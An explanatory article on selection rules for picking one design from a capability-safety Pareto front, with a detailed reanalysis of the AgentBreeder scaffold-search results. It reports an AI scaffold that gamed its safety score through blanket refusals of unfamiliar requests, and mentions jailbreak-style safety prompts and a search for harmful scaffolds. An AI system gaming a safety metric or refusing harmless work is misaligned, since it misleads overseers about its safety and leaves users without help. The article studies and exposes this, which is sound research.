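# Choosing one design from a Pareto front: selection rules and gamed safety scores

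## Pareto fronts and the need to pick one design

Multi-objective optimisation is the study of problems with more than one measure of success. Emmerich and Deutz (2018), in *A tutorial on multiobjective optimization*, give the example of drug design, where a chemist wants a potent compound that is also cheap to make and has few side effects. Such measures tend to conflict, so a search that accounts for all of them usually produces a set of candidates, each a different compromise. The best available compromises form the Pareto front. Somebody still has to choose one candidate from the front to build, ship or publish a score for, and that requires judging which compromise is right.

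AI researchers now run searches of this kind over AI systems, with a capability test as one measure and a safety test as another. A *design* is one candidate system. An *objective* is a score the search is meant to improve, and a safety score used alongside the main task score is a *secondary objective*. A *selection rule* is any procedure that picks one design from a set.

### Dominance

Suppose a search has produced five designs with these (invented) scores, where higher is better.

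| Design | Capability | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 40 |
| B | 70 | 65 |
| C | 60 | 60 |
| D | 50 | 85 |
| E | 45 | 40 |

One design *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. In symbols, design $x$ dominates design $y$ if $f_i(x) \ge f_i(y)$ for every objective $i$ and $f_j(x) > f_j(y)$ for some objective $j$. (Many textbooks write the inequalities the other way round, because they minimise costs instead of maximising scores. Multiplying an objective by −1 turns one version into the other.)

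No other design in the table matches A's capability of 80 or D's safety of 85, so nothing dominates either one, and both are on the Pareto front. B is also on the front, because only A is more capable and it is less safe, while only D is safer and it is less capable. C is not on the front, because B scores higher on both objectives, 70 to 60 and 65 to 60. E is not on the front either, because all four other designs dominate it. B, C and D score higher on both objectives, while A ties with E on safety but is more capable, and a tie on one objective is enough when there is a clear win on the other.

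That leaves A, B and D, which no other design dominates. They form the *Pareto front*, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. Francis Edgeworth had described the idea earlier, so some authors use the term Edgeworth-Pareto dominance.

Removing the dominated designs from a finite set always leaves at least one design, and some remaining design dominates each one removed. The reason, as Emmerich and Deutz show, is that dominance cannot form a cycle. If X dominates Y and Y dominates Z, then X dominates Z, so a cycle would mean that a design dominates itself, which is impossible. Anyone who wants more of both objectives therefore loses nothing by ignoring C and E.

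A design on the front is not always better than one off it. C has 20 points less capability than A but 20 points more safety, so a cautious buyer might well prefer it. C is off the front only because B dominates it, and removing B would put C on the front. Adding an objective can also put a design on the front. If running cost counted and E turned out to be the cheapest of the five to run, no design would dominate E. The front therefore depends on which designs are in the set and which scores people decide to count, and changing either after the search can change the front.

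### Why the front leaves the choice open

Moving from A to B lowers capability by 10 points and raises safety by 25. Moving from B to D lowers capability by 20 points and raises safety by 20. We can't tell from the table whether either trade is good. Dominance is a partial order, meaning it ranks some pairs of designs and leaves others unranked, and the designs on a front are the ones it leaves unranked against each other.

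To rank them, someone has to say how much of one objective is worth how much of the other. Suppose one point of capability is worth $w$ points of safety. A then beats B if $10w > 25$, and B beats D if $20w > 20$. So A is the best design for anyone whose $w$ is above 2.5, B for anyone between 1 and 2.5, and D for anyone below 1. Each of the three is the right answer for somebody. (A constant exchange rate is also about the simplest preference there is. A person might instead care a great deal about safety up to 60 and hardly at all beyond it.)

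Boehmer and Wittmann (2025) write in *Picking a Representative Set of Solutions in Multiobjective Optimization* that the literature usually assumes a "decision maker" who chooses a point on the front according to subjective preferences. In AI research, the decision maker is typically a member of the team that ran the search, and often states the preference as a single formula in the methods section.

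The choice of formula matters more when the objectives conflict more. *Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) studies coding agents that should write code that both works and resists attack. These objectives conflict when an agent passes more tests because its designers loosened a check, or becomes more secure by rejecting behaviour that the program needs. But on the paper's benchmarks, the better agents often improved on both objectives together. If two objectives agreed perfectly, the front would shrink to a single best score, with no trade-off to resolve.

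### When a preference can enter

Emmerich and Deutz distinguish three moments at which the decision maker can state a preference.

The first is before the search. The decision maker fixes the exchange rate between objectives, or an equivalent, and the search then optimises a single number. *Pareto sensitivity, most-changing sub-fronts, and knee solutions* (Giovannelli, Raimundo and Vicente, 2026) lists the common forms: weights on the objectives, limits on all the objectives but one, a utility function, or target values to get close to. This is convenient, but the decision maker has to choose a trade-off before seeing which ones are available.

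The decision maker can also wait until the search is over to state a preference. The search then uses dominance alone and returns a front, and the decision maker looks at the actual trade-offs before choosing. However, the search has to cover the whole front, most of which nobody will use. Fronts can also be too large for a person to take in. Boehmer and Wittmann study "pruning" methods that cut a front down to a few representative designs, but the decision maker still has to choose among them.

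Interactive methods fall in between. The decision maker looks at interim results, says what they want more of, and lets the search continue from there.

Some researchers instead use the shape of the front to choose a design. They look for a "knee", a point where a small gain on any objective would mean a large loss on another, which makes it a natural choice. Giovannelli and colleagues offer a way to compute knees without stated preferences, but they also note that no quantitative definition of a knee is widely accepted, so anyone using this approach still has to choose a definition.

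A few devices turn up again and again in selection rules, and the table is enough to illustrate them.

*Scalarisation* means turning several scores into one number so that designs can be ranked. The simplest way is to add capability and safety, which gives B and D 135 each, A and C 120 each, and E 85.

*Normalisation* means rescaling scores so that objectives measured on different ranges can be combined, and it can decide which design wins. If the safety test had reported fractions between 0 and 1, the plain sum would be 80.4 for A and 70.65 for B, and A would win with the same five designs and the same rule. Jiang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *MOAE*, a method for improving agents on several objectives at once, object to fixed scalar scores partly because such scores depend on normalisation and weights.

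A *floor* is the minimum score a design must reach on an objective to be considered. A safety floor of 60 excludes A and E, leaving B as the most capable design.

The *ideal point* is an imaginary design with the best observed score on every objective, here 80 for capability and 85 for safety. No real design reaches it, but a rule can measure how far each one falls short. The ideal point changes when the best observed scores change. In Yu and colleagues' search, the program updated it as new designs came in. Removing the design with the best score on an objective also changes it. Without D, the ideal safety score in the table would fall from 85 to 65.

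### How a search over scaffolds works

A language model on its own turns text into more text. Engineers make it an agent by adding a *scaffold* (many papers call it a harness), which is the code and prompts that give the model its task, run its commands, keep track of earlier steps and check the work before stopping. Some scaffolds coordinate several agents. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reports that the same model fails in different ways inside different scaffolds, and that the number of tokens it uses per solved task can vary by an order of magnitude.

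Engineers used to tune scaffolds by hand. An automated search repeatedly proposes a scaffold, scores it on test tasks, keeps it if it is useful, and varies the kept scaffolds to get the next proposal. Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) named this line of work in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* and divided the problem into a search space (which scaffolds the search can express), a search algorithm (how it explores them) and an evaluation function (how it scores them). In their own algorithm, Meta Agent Search, a language model reads an archive of earlier scaffolds, describes a new idea in words, writes it as code and reviews it twice for novelty. The program then scores the scaffold, giving the model up to five attempts to fix errors, and adds it to the archive with its score before the next round. Later systems build on this loop. *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* (2026) traces it through AlphaEvolve,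 which evolves computer programs, and GEPA, which evolves prompts and already keeps a Pareto front of them. The recent systems that Shah and Kathrotia survey begin each round by diagnosing why the current scaffold failed, and test each proposed change before adopting it.

Hu and colleagues mention cost, latency and safety as possible objectives, but in their experiments they maximised only task performance. Picking a final design by one objective is easy in principle, because it is the one with the highest score, but the choice becomes harder when there is a second objective.

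### Keeping many designs and picking one

There are good reasons to keep many designs during a search, including some that look mediocre. The best scaffold that Hu and colleagues found for a set of visual puzzles used an elaborate feedback mechanism, and they traced its parts to ideas that first appeared in rounds 5, 11 and 12. Those earlier scaffolds had not scored especially well, so a search that kept only the best design so far might have discarded them.

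Searches with several objectives have a further reason to keep more than one design, since the preferred trade-off is not yet known. *AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) breeds new scaffolds from designs on capability-safety fronts. Yu and colleagues keep a separate current best for each of several weightings of functionality and security. Jiang and colleagues keep every candidate that no other dominates. They note that this archive does not by itself specify which candidate to deploy, and they apply a preference only after the search has finished.

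Deciding which designs to keep during a search is separate from picking the final one, and the two steps can draw on different sets of designs. Yu and colleagues make their final pick from all the new scaffolds evaluated in the run, including those the search had replaced, because a scaffold can lose its place under one weighting and still be the best balanced of the whole run.

There are three reasons to pick one design instead of only publishing the Pareto front. A company that wants a coding agent has to install a particular one, and a headline number in a paper has to be the score of a particular design. Yu and colleagues give the third reason, which is fair comparison. Most rival methods produce a single scaffold, so comparing against them requires a single scaffold from each run. Tests on new data or a different benchmark require one too.

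Some of the systems that Shah and Kathrotia describe partly avoid the need to pick one design. They keep several specialised scaffolds and use a router, a small program that sends each incoming task to one of them. The router still needs a rule for choosing a scaffold for each task.

Whoever picks a design should report its performance on different test items from the ones used to choose it. The *search set* contains the items used to improve and choose designs, and the *held-out set* contains items kept back to check the result. Separate sets are needed because a design can score well partly by luck. In the visual-puzzle experiment, Hu and colleagues scored scaffolds on 20 questions during the search and kept 60 others for the test. Each search question was therefore worth five percentage points of accuracy. When dozens of designs are scored that coarsely, the top one has probably been lucky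 as well as good, and its score will tend to fall on fresh questions. *StarHarness* (2026), a scaffold search for business settings, uses three sets where it can. The model that proposes changes receives results from the first set, the program accepts or rejects those changes based on hidden tasks in the second, and the third is used only for the final evaluation.

A held-out set guards against designs that score well by luck, but it helps much less when a design scores well for the wrong reason on both old and new items. *Gaming* means raising a score without improving the property it is meant to measure. For example, a system that refuses every request gets a near-perfect safety score because it never says anything harmful. It stays on the capability-safety front as long as no other design matches its safety score, even if it is useless.

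## How the AgentBreeder study picked its best designs

Rosser and Foerster's AgentBreeder search (NeurIPS 2025) produced a real design of the kind just described, one that earned a near-perfect safety score largely by refusing to answer. Several designs from the same search have published scores on the same tests, so AgentBreeder is a good test case for selection rules. The main result in the abstract is a 79.4% average rise in safety, but that number depends heavily on which design Rosser and Foerster picked from each run.

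### The search

AgentBreeder tries to make a language model safer and more capable by changing only the scaffold around it. Each scaffold is a short Python program that creates several agents, gives them roles and passes messages between them. Every agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024. The scaffolds were written by a stronger model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Rosser and Foerster call the Meta Agent. Both models are now far behind current ones, so the scores can't tell us what a scaffold can do for a model today. But the problem of choosing between designs with different strengths is the same whatever model produced the scores.

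The search started from seven seed scaffolds that Hu and colleagues had used. These are standard prompting techniques: step-by-step reasoning, voting over several chains of reasoning, self-correction, debate, stepping back to general principles, generating deliberately varied answers, and assigning expert roles. Each of 20 generations then added ten new scaffolds, or about 200 over a run.

To make a new scaffold, the Meta Agent either combined two existing ones or altered one according to an instruction drawn at random from a list, which Rosser and Foerster print in full. Eighteen of the instructions are meant to improve capability, and they range from restating the question before answering it to simulating predator-prey dynamics among the agents. Seven are meant to improve safety, for example by adding an agent responsible for ethical oversight or a fail-safe that returns a default output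 when it detects harmful patterns. The Meta Agent revised each new program twice and had up to three attempts at fixing errors.

Rosser and Foerster ran this search three times, once for each of three capability tests:

- DROP tests reading comprehension, with questions that may require counting or sorting facts from a passage. Its F1 score gives partial credit.
- MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects.
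- GPQA has graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts in the relevant field get about 65% right and non-experts about 34%.

All three runs used the same safety test. It came from the part of SaladData, a collection of harmful requests, in which the requests are disguised to get past a model's refusals. In their conference slides, Rosser and Foerster describe these as six kinds of attack on prompts already known to draw harmful responses from the underlying model. That helps explain why even the safest seed scored only 40.8 out of 100.

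The study also scored helpfulness using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong, on health, law, politics and other subjects. The search optimised only capability and safety. According to the slides, Rosser and Foerster added a measure of refusal because some scaffolds had "reward hacked", or gamed, the safety objective.

The final scores come from 250 held-out questions per test. Each question is therefore worth 0.4 points, and a score near 50 has a 95% confidence interval of about six points either way. Rosser and Foerster did only one run per capability test, so the variation between runs is unknown. They describe the study as a proof of concept, with few generations, small populations and a narrow set of benchmarks.

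### What "best" meant

In the paper's text, Rosser and Foerster define the best scaffold as the one with the highest sum of capability and safety, excluding scaffolds that gamed the safety score. In their results table, however, they label the best scaffold as the one that maximises capability, safety and helpfulness.

The two descriptions could pick different designs. The label is also incomplete as a rule, because one design rarely has the top score on all three objectives, and the label doesn't specify how to combine them. The text suggests adding them up, but whether the sum includes helpfulness matters in the GPQA run.

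The exclusion is also vague. Neither the paper nor its appendices give a threshold for it, such as a minimum helpfulness score or a maximum refusal rate. It may have been a judgement made after reading the scaffolds' outputs, which would be a reasonable way to catch gaming but hard for others to repeat. A reader who wants an exact rule would have to look for one in the public code.

Other researchers state their selection rules more explicitly. Yu and colleagues give theirs as an equation, compute it on the search set only, and break ties in favour of the earlier generation. Jiang and colleagues also state their deployment rule, and they apply the same rule to the rival search methods in their main comparison. A reader who had the search scores from either paper could work out which design the researchers should have chosen.

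Rosser and Foerster probably picked AgentBreeder's best designs using validation scores, meaning scores on the questions used during the search. They plot those scores in figures but do not tabulate them, and the scores in their tables come from the held-out questions. Readers therefore can't reproduce the selection from the tables, and a design that won the selection can rank second there.

### Three designs from the GPQA run

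Three designs from the GPQA run show the problem well, and they will be the test case for the other selection rules. Their held-out scores are below.

| Design | Capability (GPQA) | Safety (SaladData) | Helpfulness (TruthfulQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability-first | 39.2 | 52.0 | 57.6 |
| Gamed | 31.2 | 95.2 | 49.6 |
| Reported | 36.8 | 49.2 | 86.8 |

The *capability-first* design has the highest GPQA score. The *gamed* design has by far the highest safety score, and the *reported* design is the one Rosser and Foerster present as the best of the run.

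The gamed design worked by giving a stock refusal to questions outside its domain. The search had evolved it to answer questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and most SaladData requests look nothing like a GPQA question. A scaffold that refuses anything unfamiliar will therefore refuse most harmful requests without having to detect harm.

This showed up in the helpfulness score. TruthfulQA questions are also outside the domain, but they are harmless, and a useful assistant should answer them. The gamed design scored 49.6, 43% below the reported design's 86.8. Its GPQA score of 31.2 was also slightly lower than the best seed's 32.4, so the search had not gained any capability in exchange.

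The design may have grown out of the instruction to add a fail-safe with a default output. This is a guess, but a search that rewards safe responses could plausibly turn a sensible safeguard into a blanket refusal by applying the default output too widely.

The score of 95.2 comes from held-out SaladData questions, which were as far outside the design's domain as the questions used in the search, so only a different kind of test could reveal the problem.

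The capability-first design is harder to judge. Its helpfulness of 57.6 is only 8 points above the gamed design's and 29.2 points below the reported design's. A helpfulness floor of 55 would exclude only the gamed design, while a floor of 60 would exclude both. Rosser and Foerster don't state a threshold, so it's unclear whether they considered the capability-first design a legitimate candidate.

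The capability-first design beats the reported one on both objectives that the search optimised, by 39.2 to 36.8 on capability and by 52.0 to 49.2 on safety. It therefore dominates the reported design, which is not on the capability-safety front of its own run. On these numbers, any rule that rewards only capability and safety would pick the capability-first design over the reported one. That includes the rule in the paper's text, unless the exclusion also removed the capability-first design.

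The published numbers fit at least three explanations. The reported design may have been ahead on the validation scores but behind on the held-out questions. Rosser and Foerster may have counted helpfulness, as the label in their table suggests, in which case the reported design's large lead there easily outweighs its small deficits elsewhere. Or they may have judged that the capability-first design had gamed its safety score too.

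The capability-first design leads by 2.4 points on capability, or about six questions out of 250, and by 2.8 points on safety, or about seven. Both gaps are well within the error bars, so a repeat of the test could easily reverse them. The two designs are best treated as about level on capability and safety, and the reported one is far more helpful. That makes it a sensible choice, but the reason for choosing it is helpfulness, which the text's definition of "best" leaves out.

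The reported design also looks less impressive beside earlier work. In a separate experiment, Rosser and Foerster retested the scaffold that Hu and colleagues' search had found for GPQA, this time with GPT-4o mini. It scored 37.4 on GPQA and 61.0 on SaladData, both higher than the reported design, although that search had optimised only task performance. The scores are not strictly comparable, because this test used 500 questions and the main results used 250. Rosser and Foerster's table also has no helpfulness score for the older scaffold, so it could be another design that refuses too much.

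### Recalculating the headline

The 79.4% is the average of three percentage gains, one from each run. Each gain compares the safety score $s$ of the reported design with that of the safest seed:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{s - 40.8}{40.8}$$

The reported designs from the DROP and MMLU runs scored 86.0 and 84.4 on safety, gains of 110.8% and 106.9%. The reported GPQA design scored 49.2, a gain of 20.6%. The mean gain across the three designs is 79.4%.

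The average safety score across the three runs rose substantially, from 40.8 to 73.2, but this 32.4-point gain is not typical of any single run. Safety more than doubled in the DROP and MMLU runs and rose by about a fifth in the GPQA run. The GPQA gain was 8.4 points, roughly the largest difference that chance alone would often produce between two scores on 250 questions each. The DROP and MMLU gains are much too large to be noise.

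The averages in this table show how much the headline figure depends on which designs count as the best. Rosser and Foerster publish only the first. The others come from the same arithmetic, using their scores and the same baseline, and differ only in the choice of designs.

| Designs used | Mean safety gain, DROP and MMLU runs | Safety gain, GPQA run | Mean of all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported design in every run | 108.8% | 20.6% | 79.4% |
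| Gamed design for GPQA, reported designs elsewhere | 108.8% | 133.3% | 117.0% |
| Capability-first design for GPQA, reported designs elsewhere | 108.8% | 27.5% | 81.7% |
| Most capable design in every run | 23.0% | 27.5% | 24.5% |

Including the gamed design raises the headline improvement from 79.4% to 117.0%. Rosser and Foerster could have published the larger figure if they had never looked at helpfulness, and every score behind it would have been a genuine held-out score. They deserve credit for leaving the design out and for describing the gaming openly.

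The average is 81.7% with the capability-first design and 79.4% with the reported one, so it matters little to the headline figure that Rosser and Foerster's reason for preferring the reported design is uncertain. The decision to exclude the gamed design affects that figure a great deal.

Taking the most capable design in every run gives the lowest average gain, 24.5%. A company that wanted the strongest agent and hoped for some safety as well might choose this way, though nobody who cared mainly about safety would. That company should expect a gain closer to a quarter than to four fifths.

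The baseline is also less solid than it looks. AgentBreeder has a "red" mode, which searches for scaffolds that are capable and harmful, to find weaknesses before somebody else does. For that experiment, Rosser and Foerster scored the same seven seeds again on an inverted version of SaladData that counts unsafe responses. The seed that assigns expert roles scored 46.4 for harm, which implies a safety score of 53.6, but its safety score in the main results is 18.0.

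A difference of more than 35 points is far outside the error bars, so something besides the choice of questions probably differed between the two evaluations. If 53.6 were the baseline, the average gain of the reported designs would fall to 36.6%, and the reported GPQA design would be less safe than the best seed. 40.8 is still the better baseline because it comes from the same set of results as the designs it is compared with. But the percentage gain in the abstract is sensitive to this baseline, which is low and unstable.

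The AgentBreeder abstract gives the 79.4% without mentioning that some designs were excluded. The slides attribute it to the "best discovered scaffold" and mention the gaming, but do not connect the two. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a later study of how scaffolds affect the measured safety of six models, cites the 79.4% as part of its evidence that scaffold design is a major influence on safety. The DROP and MMLU runs support that view, but the GPQA run gives it much weaker support, a difference that the average does not show.

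### Which designs had the capability gains

The abstract also states that the safety gains came "while maintaining or improving capability scores", which a reader would naturally take to mean that the same designs achieved both. Unlike the reported DROP design, the reported GPQA design did beat the best seeds on both safety and capability, though by less than the headline figures suggest.

For GPQA, Rosser and Foerster report a headline capability gain of up to 21.0%. The best seed scored 32.4, and a 21.0% gain on that is 39.2, the score of the capability-first design. The reported design scored 36.8, a gain of 13.6%. The headline capability gain therefore comes from the capability-first design, while the GPQA part of the headline safety gain comes from the reported design. The capability-first design was also slightly safer, so using it for both claims would have raised the average safety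 gain to 81.7% without changing the 21.0%. Its weakness was helpfulness, which neither headline figure includes.

The slides list the 79% average safety gain, the 110% peak and the 21% GPQA gain one after another. The peak comes from a different run, so these three numbers describe at least three different designs. No single scaffold more than doubled its safety score and also gained 21% on GPQA. Each number is accurate as a maximum or an average, but somebody deciding whether to install a scaffold would need to see all of its scores.

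The DROP run is the real exception to the claim. Its reported design scored 62.0 on reading comprehension, while the best seed scored 78.0, and a loss of about a fifth is too large to put down to chance. The design also scored 45 points higher on safety, more than double the best seed's score, so some people would gladly accept the trade. Selecting by the sum of capability and safety allows this trade because the safety gain is larger than the 16-point capability loss.

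A design that gave up less capability for safety may have been available. The red-mode search, which looked for harmful scaffolds, also used DROP. Its most capable design scored 75.0 on the benchmark, 13 points more than the reported DROP design. Its harm score was 26.0, which implies a safety score of 74.0, about 10 points below the reported designs of the DROP and MMLU runs. The two DROP searches had separate evaluations, and the disagreement over the expert-roles seed is a reason not to rely too heavily on the comparison. Still, a buyer who needed an agent for reading comprehension might well have preferred the red-mode design.

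## Sums and weighted scores

The simplest way to resolve a trade-off like the one in the DROP run is to add each design's scores and choose the design with the highest total. Rosser and Foerster added capability and safety scores this way after excluding gamed designs. The more general rule is the *weighted sum*, which multiplies each score by a weight before adding. *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives* (Parnell and Trainor, 2009) describes an additive model of this kind as the most common one for analyzing decisions with several objectives.

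### A weight is an exchange rate

With two objectives, the weighted sum of a design $x$ is

$$S(x) = w_c\,c(x) + w_s\,s(x)$$

where $c(x)$ and $s(x)$ are its capability and safety scores and $w_c$ and $w_s$ are the weights. If a design loses one point of capability, its total falls by $w_c$. To make up the loss it needs $w_c/w_s$ more points of safety. That ratio is the exchange rate between the two objectives. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, for example, one point of capability is worth four points of safety.

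Only the ratio of the weights affects the ranking. Doubling both weights doubles every total and keeps the designs in the same order, so people usually make the weights add up to 1.

That convention hides how sharply the exchange rate rises at high weights. Raising the capability weight from 0.50 to 0.55 raises the exchange rate for a capability point from 1 to about 1.2, but raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 more than doubles the rate, from 9 to 19. Miettinen, in *Nonlinear Multiobjective Optimization*, lists among the method's drawbacks that weights are hard to understand, that a small change in them can move the solution dramatically, and that evenly spaced weights do not give evenly spaced solutions. Anyone choosing a weight will probably do better to choose the exchange rate first and calculate the weight from it.

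### Positive weights never pick a dominated design

The weighted sum has one solid guarantee. If every weight is positive, no other design dominates the winner.

To see why, suppose that design $x$ has the highest total and that some other design $y$ dominates it. Then $y$ scores at least as well as $x$ on every objective and strictly higher on at least one. Because the weights are positive, each term in $y$'s total is at least as large as the matching term in $x$'s, and at least one is strictly larger. So $y$ has a higher total than $x$, which is a contradiction. Therefore no design dominates $x$.

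The weights have to be positive for the last step to work. If capability has a weight of zero, a design scoring (10, 90) ties with one scoring (20, 90), and the rule may return the worse one.

In the GPQA run, no positive weights on capability and safety can make the reported design the winner, because the capability-first design dominates it.

### Designs that no weights select

The reverse does not hold. A design can be undominated and still lose at every possible weighting.

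Three invented designs have capability and safety scores of (90, 20), (55, 50) and (20, 90). None dominates another. The middle design has 35 fewer points of capability than the first and 30 more of safety, so it scores higher only if a capability point is worth less than 0.86 safety points. It has 35 more points of capability than the last and 40 fewer of safety, so it scores higher only if a capability point is worth more than 1.14 safety points. Both conditions can't hold at once, so no weighted sum ranks the middle design first. With equal weights, the totals are 110, 105 and 110.

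A design is *supported* if it wins or ties for first place under at least one set of weights, and an undominated design is *unsupported* if it never does.

The reason is easiest to see on a graph with capability along the bottom and safety up the side. All the points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the weights fix its slope. Finding the winner means sliding that line outward, away from the origin, until it is about to leave the last design behind. Whatever the slope, the last design it touches is one that sticks out. A design that sits in a dent between two others is never the last. Das and Dennis (1997), in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*, give a geometrical argument for the general result, which is that weighted sums reach every part of a Pareto curve only when the curve is convex. (They minimise their objectives. Where higher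 scores are better, the condition is that the front bulges outward.)

Whether this is a defect depends on what the chooser can do. The point halfway between the two outer designs is (55, 55), which is as capable as the middle design and safer. A company that sent each task to one of the outer designs at random, with equal probability, would get those scores on average and would not need the middle design. But half of its tasks would go to a system with a safety score of 20. A company that can install only one design, or can't accept a system that unsafe, has good reason to want (55, 50), which no choice of weights will select.

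### Straight-line fronts

A straight front is the borderline case between a bulge and a dent. If the exchange rate matches the slope of the front, every design on it ties. At any other rate, one of the two ends wins. A chooser who gradually adjusts the weights will therefore see no change until the rate crosses the slope, when the choice jumps from one end to the other.

Plaut (2026) found something close to this in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*. Plaut trained four small open-weight models to be safer, more helpful or both, using direct preference optimisation, which shows a model pairs of outputs and shifts it towards the preferred one. The models were then tested on ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks with simulated tools, on which another language model grades the agent's safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Across all the training recipes, the changes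 in safety and helpfulness fell near a downward-sloping line, which accounts for about three quarters of the variation ($R^2 = 0.77$).

The averages below come from Plaut's published scores for one of the two training settings, taken over all four models and both graders.

| Trained on | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 2.21 | 1.48 |
| Both at once | 1.67 | 2.13 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 1.62 | 2.24 |
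| Safety only | 1.48 | 2.39 |

From the top row to the bottom, safety rises by about 1.25 points for each point of helpfulness lost. The bottom row has the best weighted score if a helpfulness point is worth less than about 1.1 safety points, and the top row has the best if it is worth more than about 1.3. Between those values, the "safety, then helpfulness" recipe scores best because it lies slightly outside the line between the other two.

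No weighted sum selects the recipe that trained on both at once, although none of the other three dominates it, so it is an unsupported design. This is surprising because Plaut trained it on a weighted sum, to prefer outputs with a higher average of the two scores. But the gaps are only hundredths of a point, and repeating the experiment could easily put it back on the line.

Not every agent falls on this line. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which Plaut scored on the same benchmark, averaged 2.54 on helpfulness and 2.35 on safety, so it would outscore the four recipes at almost any weights. Plaut leaves open whether the trade-off comes from the training method, from a lack of examples that were good on both scores, or from a real conflict between the objectives. The study is a good illustration of a straight front, but it covers only one benchmark and one training method, so it is weak evidence that such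 fronts are common.

### The three GPQA designs

On capability and safety alone, the plain sum gives the gamed design 126.4, the capability-first design 91.2 and the reported design 86.0. To find out how much weight on capability it takes to change the winner, let $w$ be the capability weight and $1-w$ the safety weight. The capability-first design beats the gamed one when

$$39.2w + 52.0(1-w) > 31.2w + 95.2(1-w)$$

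This simplifies to $8w > 43.2(1-w)$, or $w > 0.84$. The capability-first design wins only if a point on GPQA is worth more than 5.4 points of safety; otherwise the gamed design wins.

The same calculation works for the other two runs, comparing the most capable design with the safest one that Rosser and Foerster report.

| Run | Most capable design (capability / safety) | Safest design (capability / safety) | Break-even rate (safety points per capability point) |
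|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 79.0 / 46.4 | 62.0 / 86.0 | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 85.2 / 54.0 | 84.0 / 84.4 | 25.3 |
| GPQA | 39.2 / 52.0 | 31.2 / 95.2 | 5.4 |

An unweighted sum uses a rate of 1, well below all three, so among these designs it picks the safest one in every run. In the MMLU run hardly anyone would object, because the safest design gives up only three questions out of 250. In the GPQA run, the safest design is the one that refuses unfamiliar questions.

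The gamed design still wins when helpfulness is included. With equal weights on all three objectives, it totals 176.0, against 172.8 for the reported design and 148.8 for the capability-first one. It is 37.2 points less helpful than the reported design, but its 46-point lead on safety outweighs its combined deficit on the other two objectives.

A small change in the weights is enough to reverse this. If capability and safety each have a weight of 1 and helpfulness has a weight of $h$, the reported design wins when

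$$86.0 + 86.8h > 126.4 + 49.6h$$

or when $h$ is above about 1.09. Helpfulness then has 35% of the total weight instead of 33%. It would be hard to find a principle that justifies one of those figures and rules out the other.

The 3.2-point lead is also well within the noise, so the three-objective sum doesn't reliably distinguish the gamed design from the reported one. The lead is a net difference of eight questions across three tests of 250 each. If we combine the published error bars and treat them as independent, the difference between the two totals is uncertain by about 13 points either way.

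### What "equal weights" depends on

In an unweighted sum of percentage scores, the objective with the wider spread has more influence on the result, regardless of how important the chooser thinks it is. The three designs span 8 points on capability, from 31.2 to 39.2, and 46 points on safety, from 49.2 to 95.2, so safety has more influence on their totals.

A common remedy is to rescale each score to the range that the candidates cover:

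$$\text{rescaled score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{lowest}}{\text{highest} - \text{lowest}}$$

The best candidate on each objective then gets 1 and the worst gets 0.

| Design | Capability | Safety | Helpfulness | Sum of first two | Sum of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability-first | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 1.06 | 1.28 |
| Gamed | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reported | 0.70 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.70 |

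The capability-first design now wins on two objectives, and the reported design wins on three. The weights are still equal and the designs are unchanged, but the gamed design now loses both comparisons.

Rescaling did this by changing the exchange rate between capability and safety. Eight points of capability now count the same as 46 points of safety, so one capability point is worth 5.75 safety points, just above the break-even rate of 5.4. Other ways of putting the scores on a common scale give different rates.

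| Scale | Safety points per capability point | Winner on two objectives | Winner on three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw percentage points | 1.00 | Gamed | Gamed |
| Share of the best seed's score | 1.26 | Gamed | Gamed |
| Candidates' range | 5.75 | Capability-first | Reported |
| Candidates' standard deviation | 6.28 | Capability-first | Reported |

The second row's scale is close to the one Rosser and Foerster use for their main results, which they report as percentage gains over the best seed. All four scales are reasonable, and a researcher could describe any of them as weighting the objectives equally.

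Under the range method, a design that can't win can still affect which design does. On two objectives, the reported design can't win at any positive weights, but its 49.2 for safety sets the bottom of the scale. That is the only reason the capability-first design scores 0.06 for safety instead of 0. Without the reported design, the capability-first and gamed designs would each have a 1 and a 0, and would tie.

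The scale of a score can also change between the search and the final test. To get a clearer signal during the search, AgentBreeder scored new scaffolds on a balanced sample, in which a simple step-by-step agent had answered half of the questions correctly and half incorrectly. That kind of agent scored 80.0 on the held-out MMLU questions, so it got about a fifth of them wrong. A scaffold that fixed all of that agent's mistakes and made no new ones would gain about 20 points on the held-out set but 50 on the balanced one. On GPQA, where the same agent scored 31.2, the scaffold would gain about 69 points on the held-out set and 50 on the balanced one. If Rosser and Foerster chose their designs by adding up the search scores, as seems likely, their equal weights implied a different trade-off between the scores in each run from the one that the published tables suggest.

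### The case for a plain sum

Still, a plain sum has advantages. Anyone can check it with a calculator. It uses all the scores, so a design that does badly on one can win only by doing very well on the rest. It also gives researchers no weights to tune. With helpfulness included, each of the three GPQA designs is the best at something, so each wins at some set of weights. A team that chose its weights after seeing the results could therefore justify whichever design it liked. Fixing the weights at 1 to 1 prevents this, at least if the team also chooses the units in advance.

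Weighted sums also have some practical support. Google Cloud's *Multi-objective optimization*, a guide for users of the AlphaEvolve program search, offers a weighted sum as its first option and says that combined scores are easier to reason about and debug. It also warns that a search given separate scores on five benchmarks can overfit to some of them, whereas giving it only their sum "generalized better to unseen benchmarks". The guide gives no figures for this, and its advice concerns the score that guides a search, not the choice of a final design.

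Braun (2018) points out in *Scalarized Preferences in Multi-objective Optimization* that combining the objectives into one number identifies a single best compromise but reveals nothing about others that might change the decision maker's mind. Someone who sees only the winning total of 176.0 won't learn that a design three points behind is far more helpful. Publishing all the scores for the leading designs, as Rosser and Foerster did, easily fixes this.

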